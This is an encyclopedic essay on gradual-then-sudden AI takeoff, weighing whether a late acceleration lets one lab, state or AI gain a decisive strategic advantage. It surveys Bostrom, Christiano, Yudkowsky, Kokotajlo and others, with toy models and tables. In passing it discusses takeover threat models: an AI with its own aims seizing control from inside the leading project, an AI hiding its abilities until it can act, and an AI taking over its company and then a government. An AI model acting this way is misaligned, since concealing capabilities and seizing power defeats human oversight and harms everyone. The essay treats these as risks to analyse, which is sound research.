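# Gradual-then-sudden AI takeoff and whether it reopens a window for decisive action

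## What a gradual-then-sudden takeoff is and what a decisive window would be

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. When it starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. Someone can think human-level AI is decades off and still expect the climb from there to take a month. The usual picture comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom plots the ability of the most capable AI system over time. The line passes the level of one human adult, then the level of all humanity combined, and ends far above both at what he calls strong superintelligence. The "crossover" is the point on the line after which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

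In a gradual-then-sudden takeoff, AI improves steadily until it does most AI research, and then progress speeds up sharply but continuously. Interest in this scenario comes mainly from the worry that a developer or state far enough ahead of everyone else might decide the world's future alone. Steady progress among close rivals seems to rule that out, but a late acceleration might make it possible again.

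### Jumps, steepness and the world beforehand

Writers on AI takeoff have used "slow" and "fast", or "soft" and "hard", to make quite different claims. Some use these words to say whether progress includes a sudden jump. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, so that no single project advances far beyond everything before it.

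Continuous progress can still be steep. Barnett's example is generative adversarial networks, a family of image-making programs. They produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, though each paper made only a small improvement on the last. His later catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), notes that some readers objected to "continuous" and preferred "gradual", because a curve can be continuous in the mathematical sense and still rise steeply. A gradual-then-sudden takeoff is continuous throughout but gradual only in its first part.

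A smooth takeoff may even be shorter than a sudden one. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that if progress is smooth, AI has been helping to build better AI all along, which should bring the end of the takeoff sooner. A commenter adds that the takeoff could be short even without this help. If superintelligence takes only about three times as much computing power to train as the first AI that transforms the economy, ordinary growth in the size of training runs could carry developers from one to the other in a year, without a sudden jump.

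Equally steep takeoffs could also lead to very different outcomes, depending on what AI rivals already have when the steep part begins. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a short wiki page about the hybrid scenario, proposes discussing the shape of progress before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff itself. It quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler, who expects any fast takeoff to come in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". In such a world, governments and companies already own strong AI when the steep part begins, and some of them can use it to defend themselves. The page also suggests that even Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher best known for arguing that gradual progress leaves no decisive moment, would probably predict a sudden win for one side if somebody dropped a self-improving AI into a world with no other capable AI.

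### How a smooth curve can end fast

AI can speed up AI research by doing part of the work, such as writing code or analysing experiments. The factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work is usually called uplift. Faster research yields a better AI sooner, and the better AI gives a larger uplift. If this loop runs on software improvements alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The loop may stall if AI lacks research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results) or if developers run short of experiment compute (the computing power available for testing ideas).

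None of this requires a threshold at which AI suddenly starts to help. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) presents the gradualist case that AI should speed up AI development slightly before it does so significantly, and significantly before it does so radically. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts accepts that each cycle of the loop would be only a little faster than the last, but adds that people living through it might not be able to tell the result from a jump.

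In a toy example of Bostrom's, human researchers working alone double an AI's capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as they do, and its contribution keeps growing with its capability. Bostrom counts the AI's help only from the crossover onward, which puts a kink in the capability curve. If the help counts from the beginning, in proportion to the AI's capability, the kink disappears.

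If the AI starts at one sixteenth of its crossover capability, the first four doublings take about 17, 15, 13 and 11 months, a little over four and a half years in all. The next four take about 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, less than a year and a half in all, even though there is no day on which the trend breaks.

In theory, all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would then fit into about seven weeks. Real systems would run into physical limits first, as Bostrom notes. The example also assumes that no doubling is harder than the one before, which may well be false of real research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, finds that growth towards a vertical line is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, and that some curves rise faster than exponentially without ever reaching one. The example therefore shows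 that a smooth process can end suddenly, but not whether AI development will.

### What AI could do and what it changes

All of the above concerns capability takeoff, the growth in what AI could do. Impact takeoff is the growth in what AI actually changes in the economy or the balance of power. Bostrom's timescale, from human level to superintelligence, measures capability, while Christiano defines a slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles, which is a measure of impact.

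Impact can lag far behind capability. Firms need time to reorganize work around a new technology, regulators and threatened workers may resist it, and cautious managers may keep important decisions in human hands. A developer might also keep its best systems in-house to speed up its own research. One commenter on Raemon's essay expects that if superhuman AI comes soon and the feedback loop runs on software, AI will be far beyond human ability before the world economy grows at, say, 25% a year. Anyone relying on economic statistics for a warning would then get it too late.

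For the leader, however, the lag is a disadvantage. A developer with a vastly better model in its data centre has gone through a capability takeoff, but its rivals still have their factories and armies. The leader gains power over those rivals only once it can turn the model into something that affects those factories and armies.

### One winner or several

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead, in technology or other advantages, large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, describes it more simply as the ability to take over the world. This is a high bar, and how high depends on everyone else's defences. Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that an AI with only a modest general lead might clear it through one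 capability that defenders could not match, such as biological weapons, provided it could also keep itself running afterwards. In his view, a very fast takeoff would be enough to give an AI such an advantage but may not be necessary.

In Bostrom's analysis, whether any project gets that far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's lead over the next. If going from human level to superintelligence takes hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before another has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be making the transition at the same time, with none overwhelmingly ahead at any point. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

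To get a feel for the gaps, he looked at six twentieth-century technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build:

| Technology | Approximate gap between first and second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

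All of these gaps are longer than a takeoff of a few days and shorter than one of several decades. A one-year takeoff is shorter than some of them and longer than others, so one project would go through it alone if the gap were as long as the fission bomb's, but not if it were as short as human spaceflight's. Six cases are not much evidence, and they all involve hardware that takes time to build, whereas software might spread faster. Gaps also tend to narrow through diffusion, which is the spread of AI into wide use, including by the leader's rivals. Fast followers, competitors that catch up cheaply by using or copying what the leader has produced, tend to narrow them too.

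Bostrom notes that a takeoff of uneven speed complicates the comparison. He pictures two cyclists on a steep hill. The one in front reaches the top and accelerates down the far side while the other is still climbing, so the distance between them grows. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches its crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage even though the two takeoffs overlap.

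In the example, the leader's time lead stays at six months while the capability gap grows. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is at the same moment. On the smooth toy curve described earlier, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.3 times as capable as the follower's when the curve is six years from turning vertical, 1.5 times at the crossover, and nearly 8 times with one month to go. Whether the time lead would stay constant is disputed, as is how much power an eightfold gap would confer. *The polarity problem draft*, a later essay on whether one AI system or several would end up in control, therefore compares the lag between systems with the speed at which the first one gains power.

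### Having a window and using it

A window is a limited period in which one actor has a decisive strategic advantage that it lacked before and may lose later. The standard historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had, or been able to build, a decisive military advantage in those years. One participant doubts even that in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from an online reading group on his book, arguing that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of a few cities might not have broken it.

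If the United States had such a window, it did not use it. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the government proposed something milder, the Baruch plan, which would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Bostrom lists reasons human organisations might hold back in such a position, including the cost, uncertainty about the result, and the conspirators' fear of one another. He thinks several of these would matter less to a superintelligent AI, and that a big enough technological lead would also reduce the cost.

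The prospect of a decisive window can change behaviour before the window opens. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. The Americans would have a strong incentive to use their advantage at once, and the Chinese would have a strong incentive to do something drastic first, perhaps attacking American data centres.

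One proposed use of a window is a pivotal act, an action by one actor that ends the danger of someone building catastrophic AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, restricts the term so that even curing cancer would not count. A pivotal process reaches the same result through many institutions, each doing a part. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, illustrates the difference with a worldwide network of devices that would disable any computers running rogue AI. Setting up the network would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each installed a piece.

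Gradual progress seemed to leave no window for a single actor to gain a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) says he had heard this claim on several occasions, and disputes it. In the 2014 reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

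In the remaining case, the rapid change comes at the end of a long gradual phase, when rivals are close behind and already have strong AI of their own. A speed-up might then reopen the window for the leading company, a government that had taken the company over, or the AI itself. The window might close quickly. In Bostrom's worked case, the follower completes its own takeoff six months after the leader, so the leader would have about that long unless it stopped the follower.

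## The view that gradual progress leaves no decisive moment

The best-known case for this view is Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so someone will have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. He adds that the weaker AI would be almost as useful for increasing economic growth and military strength. If he is right on both counts, slightly weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones appear.

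Christiano expects somebody to build the weaker version because it would be profitable. Suppose a developer can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He argues that a rival could also have spent less money sooner, gained a large military advantage and used it to seize the developer's assets.

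Christiano thinks most technologies have developed like this, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. But he gives a fast AI takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of the debate over the essay.

His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since 2008 that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few hours to a few years. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing, and had trouble agreeing even on a bet that would test their views before it was too late to matter.

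### The output test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise a single year in which output doubled could satisfy the test by itself. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, and doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

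The test rules out a jump from ordinary growth to yearly doubling with little in between, but it still allows a lot of acceleration, as two hypothetical paths show. Output doubles in the fifth year on both paths.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Output after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate doubles each year | 6% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 2.2 times the starting level |
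| Growth rate triples each year | 1% | 4% | 11% | 33% | 1.6 times the starting level |

Of the two paths, only the first counts as slow, even though its growth goes from 6% to 100% in four years. Christiano himself warns that a slow takeoff would give governments only a few years to respond while the world changed very quickly.

### Why no company would get far ahead

If weak systems already earn money, investors will put more into stronger ones. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected spending to be more like trillions by the time of takeoff. With that much money in the field, several teams will be working on any approach that looks promising, and they will already have found the easy gains. A new idea may save a struggling project, but it will seldom put one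 far ahead of the best existing system.

Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano replies that Go programs had mostly been written by individual programmers until a large laboratory took an interest, and that even then the jump amounted to a few years of progress. He argues that nobody could make a similar jump in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars. He says his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

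When gaps are small, rivals can close them by buying, copying or stealing the leader's technology. The leader could try to prevent this by selling nothing. But in a reply to Kokotajlo's 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Christiano pointed out that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more inventions. A company that refuses to sell will end up with fewer inventions than competitors that sell.

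The claim that no project will out-innovate the rest of the world combined rests on the advantage of trading discoveries. If ten equal projects each make ten discoveries a year and nine of them trade with one another, each of the nine has 90 new discoveries to build on. The tenth keeps to itself and has only ten, so it would have to be nine times as productive as any of the others to keep up. Kokotajlo objects that a secretive leader could still use what everyone else publishes, which would give it 100 discoveries to their 90.

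A company also starts very small relative to the world economy. One that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of world output and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Christiano argues that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already absorb a large share of the world's spending. He would think of a project that large as a coalition of states.

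Alexander concludes that if takeoff is slow, ordinary political and economic competition will decide most of the outcome. People will have many opportunities to influence it, but nobody will be able to control it.

### How growth can explode without a winner

Christiano accepts that progress will become extremely fast. He imagines AI research accelerating continuously, with doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how fast AI will be improving itself when it takes over from human researchers.

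At the crossover, when AI contributes as much to its own improvement as human researchers do, total progress is only twice what the humans would manage alone. Progress speeds up, but capability does not jump from doubling once a year to doubling every ten seconds. Such a jump would require AI to skip all the speeds in between. Christiano compares this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, not when it became infinitely fast.

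He expects AI to take roughly a year to double its impact after the crossover point. He also argues that years before any AI could improve itself explosively within a day, there would have been a system that could do the same in a month, and that system would have exploded first. The month-long explosion should likewise have had a slower predecessor. Repeating the argument leads to a process slow enough for a whole industry to go through together.

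Growth can therefore become very steep without producing a winner. The leading company's AI improves very quickly, but so does its rivals' AI, and those rivals have been using nearly the same tools for years.

### Thresholds, chimpanzees and secrets

Yudkowsky grants that there will always be some earlier, slightly worse system, but denies that a small difference in design has to mean a small difference in effect. His example is a nuclear reactor, where each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Over 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001. The slightly worse system that came before the first self-sustaining reactor was the same reactor an hour earlier. Yudkowsky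 thinks AI might likewise go from mediocre to excellent at improving itself within a month, or even an hour.

The reactor example shows that a tiny change can separate a process that dies out from one that explodes, but the explosion need not be quick. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations. That is fast in a reactor, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI improvements took a week, one doubling would take more than 13 years. For an abrupt takeoff, the factor would have to rise well above one, or the generations would have to become very short. Christiano expects AI research to speed up noticeably before either happens.

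Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI developers, he argues, are trying to make their systems useful, so they will have made such improvements as soon as they could. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious.

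Yudkowsky answers that the history is still evidence of what is possible. Fairly few genetic changes turned an animal with a narrow range of skills into one that could build nuclear plants, so such changes exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, but it leaves open whether AI developers will find such a change all at once or in many smaller steps, each profitable. Alexander, who is sympathetic to Yudkowsky's wider argument, thought that nobody should put too much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees.

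Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will find every promising approach. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else then working on better transport, and DeepMind built AlphaGo with a small team while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. He uses the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable, discoverable things that few people know. Even if the world invests a trillion dollars in AI, somebody might spend a billion on the approach that matters before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. Christiano thinks such surprises get rarer as a field grows. He asks why AI has not already produced prototypes that went straight from useless to hugely valuable if such jumps are to be expected.

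A smaller dispute in the same exchange now has a fairly clear result. Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia, the chip designer, could charge ten times its costs, by Christiano's estimate, if competitors catch up so easily. Christiano said its lead had not been worth challenging while it sold few chips. He predicted that its markup would shrink and its shares would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, by 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. Running a profitable chip business is very different from taking over the world, but Nvidia's success counts somewhat against the idea that large rewards soon attract rivals who can match the leader.

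### Regulation and slow adoption

Even if AI improves smoothly, it may have little visible effect on the economy at first. Yudkowsky gives the example of a vaccine, where designing it in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if getting permission to sell it takes years. He thinks much of the modern economy is like this, so growth could stay on its usual trend, even with very clever AI, until an AI became strong enough to get around the institutions in its way. Alexander adds that this period could be misleadingly quiet because an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it could act on those aims.

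Christiano finds it improbable that every country would block the use of AI to help make robots, solar panels, mining equipment and semiconductors. AI does not have to reach every household either. He put Google at about 1% of the American economy and imagined it and its peers growing to 10% or 20%. But he concedes that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day changed their minds.

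Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. No such growth had occurred by late 2026.

Revenue could give an earlier indication. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests watching how much general-purpose AI earns before it transforms the world. If annual revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff by Christiano's test would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how investors valued the technology.

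One defender of the slow view has roughly calculated how much revenue should change people's minds. Suppose that on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to come during each of the six tenfold increases in annual revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. By the time revenue passes $100 billion, four of the six have happened without a takeoff. The chance of that was one in three on the fast view, but it was certain on the slow view, so the odds should shift towards the slow view by a factor of three. Those who expect a fast takeoff need not accept the starting assumption. Some of them think the dangerous systems will be of a different kind from today's, in which case revenue from today's systems doesn't indicate when the dangerous ones will arrive.

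Output could also be the wrong measure. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might bring about an irreversible shift of power before it accelerates growth. Automating most jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a political faction might gain a great deal from a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival powers in a cold war might also keep their best systems off the market. As a precedent, he notes that by 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, although world output did not begin to grow rapidly until around 1850.

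A reply to Kokotajlo's essay disputes the precedent. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Growth had therefore picked up in at least one of the conquering countries well before it was obvious in the world total. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought, but he kept his main point.

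That point weakens the output test more than it weakens the idea that rivals will stay close. An AI that helps a government plan a war may add almost nothing to world output. A decisive advantage depends on whether other governments have something similar.

### The exception for states

Christiano's argument is mainly about companies. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, he readily agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as economic and technological progress accelerated. Alexander makes a similar exception for the American and Chinese governments, and perhaps for the biggest corporations.

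A superpower needs to gain much less than a company does, because it already has an army and a large share of the world's industry. How quickly it could pull ahead depends on the pace of growth. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one doubles five times while the other doubles four times, the first ends up twice as large. That takes 125 years if the leader's economy doubles every 25 years, and five years if it doubles every year.

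Kokotajlo took this to mean that they still disagreed about companies but not about states. That distinction could disappear if a government took over its leading AI company. The company's small share of the world economy would then no longer matter much, because it could draw on the state's resources.

### When the curve turns steep

Most of this argument concerns the years before AI does most AI research, when rivals acquire money, chips and strong models of their own, and learn which methods work. They would still have all of this if progress sped up later, so anyone with a secret breakthrough would face a rich and well-equipped industry.

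Gradual progress could still leave rivals further behind. Continuity implies that a slightly worse system comes before a better one, but Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. Once progress speeds up, a constant lead in time becomes a widening gap in capability, as in the toy example earlier. Rivals can stay close in capability only if copying speeds up along with research, so that a follower who was once six months behind is only weeks behind by the end.

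The leader also has to keep selling its best AI, because a company that hoards it for several years should lose revenue and fall behind competitors that sell theirs. But if the steep phase lasts only a few months, it could end before the lost revenue matters.

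## The view that a late speed-up makes a small lead decisive

Kokotajlo built his 2019 argument around the possibility that a takeoff would end before secrecy hurt the leader too much. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he argued, there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would at some point be able to take over.

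He did not expect a group of people to try. He feared that an AI with its own aims might do it from inside the leading project. A project whose AI did what its developers wanted might instead use its position for something milder, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

The argument makes four claims:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier.
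2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Leaks and successful spying will not speed up by anything like the same factor.
4. Neither will the pressure on AI projects to make money.

### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo measures military strength with Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 400-point advantage means winning about 91% of the time, ignoring draws.

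He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were perhaps 300 points below everyone else combined, which would have given them roughly a 15% chance of winning. He also estimates that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910.

His evidence is mostly about weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and later designs made those ships obsolete in turn. By "obsolete" he means that one new ship could have beaten all the old ones together. Fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He also thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

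His explanation for why nobody took over the world is that at least a few countries were always near the front, and they kept one another in check. No would-be conqueror ever had the 30-year lead it needed over its closest rivals.

At 10 times the speed, 30 years of progress takes three years, and at 100 times the speed it takes less than four months. This calculation assumes that military power keeps pace with technology in general. If weapons and factories still took years to build, a few months' lead in research would matter much less.

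### Fuel, supplies and size

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have lost much of its strength. It started the war without enough fuel and ammunition to finish conquering western Europe, and it relied on Soviet deliveries until 1941. Tsarist Russia could not have sent the same goods, and European industry in 1910 could not have produced enough fuel or good enough steel.

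Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or spent a year or two reorganising it and then conquered the world. The reader expected the tanks to run out of fuel first. Kokotajlo called himself an armchair general and conceded that the reader might be right.

The objection weakens the example more than the general claim. A leading AI project would exist at the same time as its suppliers, so it could still buy chips and electricity. But some of those suppliers might be in rival countries, which could stop selling to it, and a comparison based only on technology omits that risk.

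The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where American forces in 2001 faced fighters whose serious weapons came mostly from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The United States was far richer and had far better technology, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure what to conclude about AI. The case at least shows that an army can win its battles without gaining lasting control, and Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires control.

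The historical comparison also concerns whole countries, and a company 30 years ahead of everyone else would still lack an army. Kokotajlo answers this objection with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. By his rough estimate, Hernán Cortés landed with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did much the same in Peru. Large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side, but Kokotajlo thinks an AI could find human allies too.

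### How a leader could hoard ideas

Kokotajlo explained how one project could get so far ahead by building on his point that a secretive leader can add its own discoveries to everything its rivals publish. In his model, the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones faster, the leader's advantage grows.

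Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to be only a little more common than today, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thinks secrets leak much more easily from an entire economy than from a single AI project.

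The leader would also need money while it kept its inventions to itself. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could rely on funding from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. He cited DeepMind, which he said was then losing about a billion dollars a year while its parent company kept funding it.

In a fast-growing economy, though, five years is a long time, and the leader's backers could fall behind too. Whoever can afford to fund the project this year may be poor in three years compared with the owners of companies that sold their AI. Kokotajlo came to see this as a strong point in the discussion of his essay.

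There are two ways around the problem. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google earns money from its search engine without publishing the algorithms. Or a government can tax the whole booming economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy. Taxation seems more secure, but the leader would then be a state, and Christiano had already agreed that a state might pull ahead.

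In Kokotajlo's own scenario, several leading companies "go quiet" early in the speed-up, backed by huge investments or government money. They continue to use public research but stop publishing their own. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut this to six months. He says that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. This arithmetic is wrong, because at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. At the slow end, the leader would be far short of the 30 years it needs.

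### Why rivals might not gang up

The projects in second to tenth place could respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo doubts they would manage it. He argues that AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than the goods in a trade agreement.

He adds that a large coalition is bad at keeping secrets, so the leader could keep using whatever leaked from it. To prevent this, the members would have to concentrate control in a few hands or impose something close to a worldwide embargo. A coalition that succeeded would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

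Part of this reply may not hold once AI does most of the research. Allies could then share a researcher by copying a file, without anyone meeting. Christiano also saw no reason for a coalition to be run by only a few people. He expected it to look much like today's world economy, and if it did, its victory would not be a takeover by a small group.

Kokotajlo himself predicted that projects would form two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. The leader would then not have to face everyone at once, but each coalition would have a rival about as strong as itself.

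### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument, saying he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. A project might have 90 more secret ideas than its rival, but the time needed to catch up depends on how fast the rival gets new ideas. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of years ahead.

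If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, a speed-up doesn't shorten the leader's lead. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first. Likewise, a three-year lead remains a three-year lead, but it gives a larger technological advantage when progress is faster.

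Real projects publish some of their work, or others copy it. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. The leader is like the front car in a race where a strong wind supplies 90% of its acceleration and pushes the car behind it just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

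Suppose, for illustration, that each project normally gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the follower can cover those 300 ideas in about four months. For its advantage to match 30 years of ordinary progress, the leader would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead. At the faster rate of 1,000 ideas a year, a leader that makes 10% of its discoveries itself would make 100 private discoveries a year. If the follower makes half as many, the lead would grow by only 50 ideas a year and take 54 years to reach 3,000.

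The table gives the time needed on the same assumptions for different speeds and different shares of in-house research.

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 years | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 18 years | 1.8 years |

Kokotajlo similarly argued that a leader responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead during a gradual takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

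He listed several things that might help the leader, such as attracting the best staff, collecting more data from more users and lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. They would have to be very strong to overcome the effect he had missed. When a commenter suggested that the essay's core claim still held, he agreed that a decisive advantage remained possible, but said that the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Such an advantage becomes less likely as progress is spread more widely. He did not replace his 30% estimate with a new one.

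### What survived the correction

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff, and that leads of this size are fairly common in technology. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

He gave no calculation for the 30%. In the table, that share produces a decisive lead within a few years only if progress is close to 100 times faster. A decisive lead would take longer if the follower did nearly as much private research as the leader, and less time if the leader's research accelerated faster than the follower's.

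He also kept the idea that small groups can capture large institutions. He imagined a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than war, usually after its own AI had taken control of the company. If that worked, the company could use the government's resources and would not need to match them.

The correction matters less if companies do more of their research internally. Once a company's own AI makes most of its discoveries, outside research, which speeds up the leader and its followers alike, contributes a smaller share. The leader could then keep more of its time lead while each month of that lead became more valuable. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast followers can copy the leader.

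Kokotajlo returned to that problem in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an article by Tom Davidson of Forethought. Kokotajlo argued that people take apart and copy a new product at human speed, however fast the leader invents the next one. He also argued that spying would become harder, because AI systems would replace the employees who might talk. He said that at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would be like a military lead of 50 years.

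Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since the copier starts with extra clues. It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides would have similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had pictured a leader with superintelligence and followers without it.

Davidson accepted that with a six-month gap and a takeoff as steep as in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, followers might well copy too slowly to catch up. But he thought they might still recover if AI progress then levelled off while the leader needed many years to build up its industry. So the leader would have to turn its small lead into a lasting advantage before the steep part of the takeoff ended.

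### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much more confident version of this view in June 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimated that better algorithms were making AI training about three times more efficient each year. Ten years at that rate would make it 100,000 times more efficient.

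Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the research workforce with a rough calculation. He expected the leading developers to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, enough to generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the output of nearly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments would leave about 100 million artificial researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

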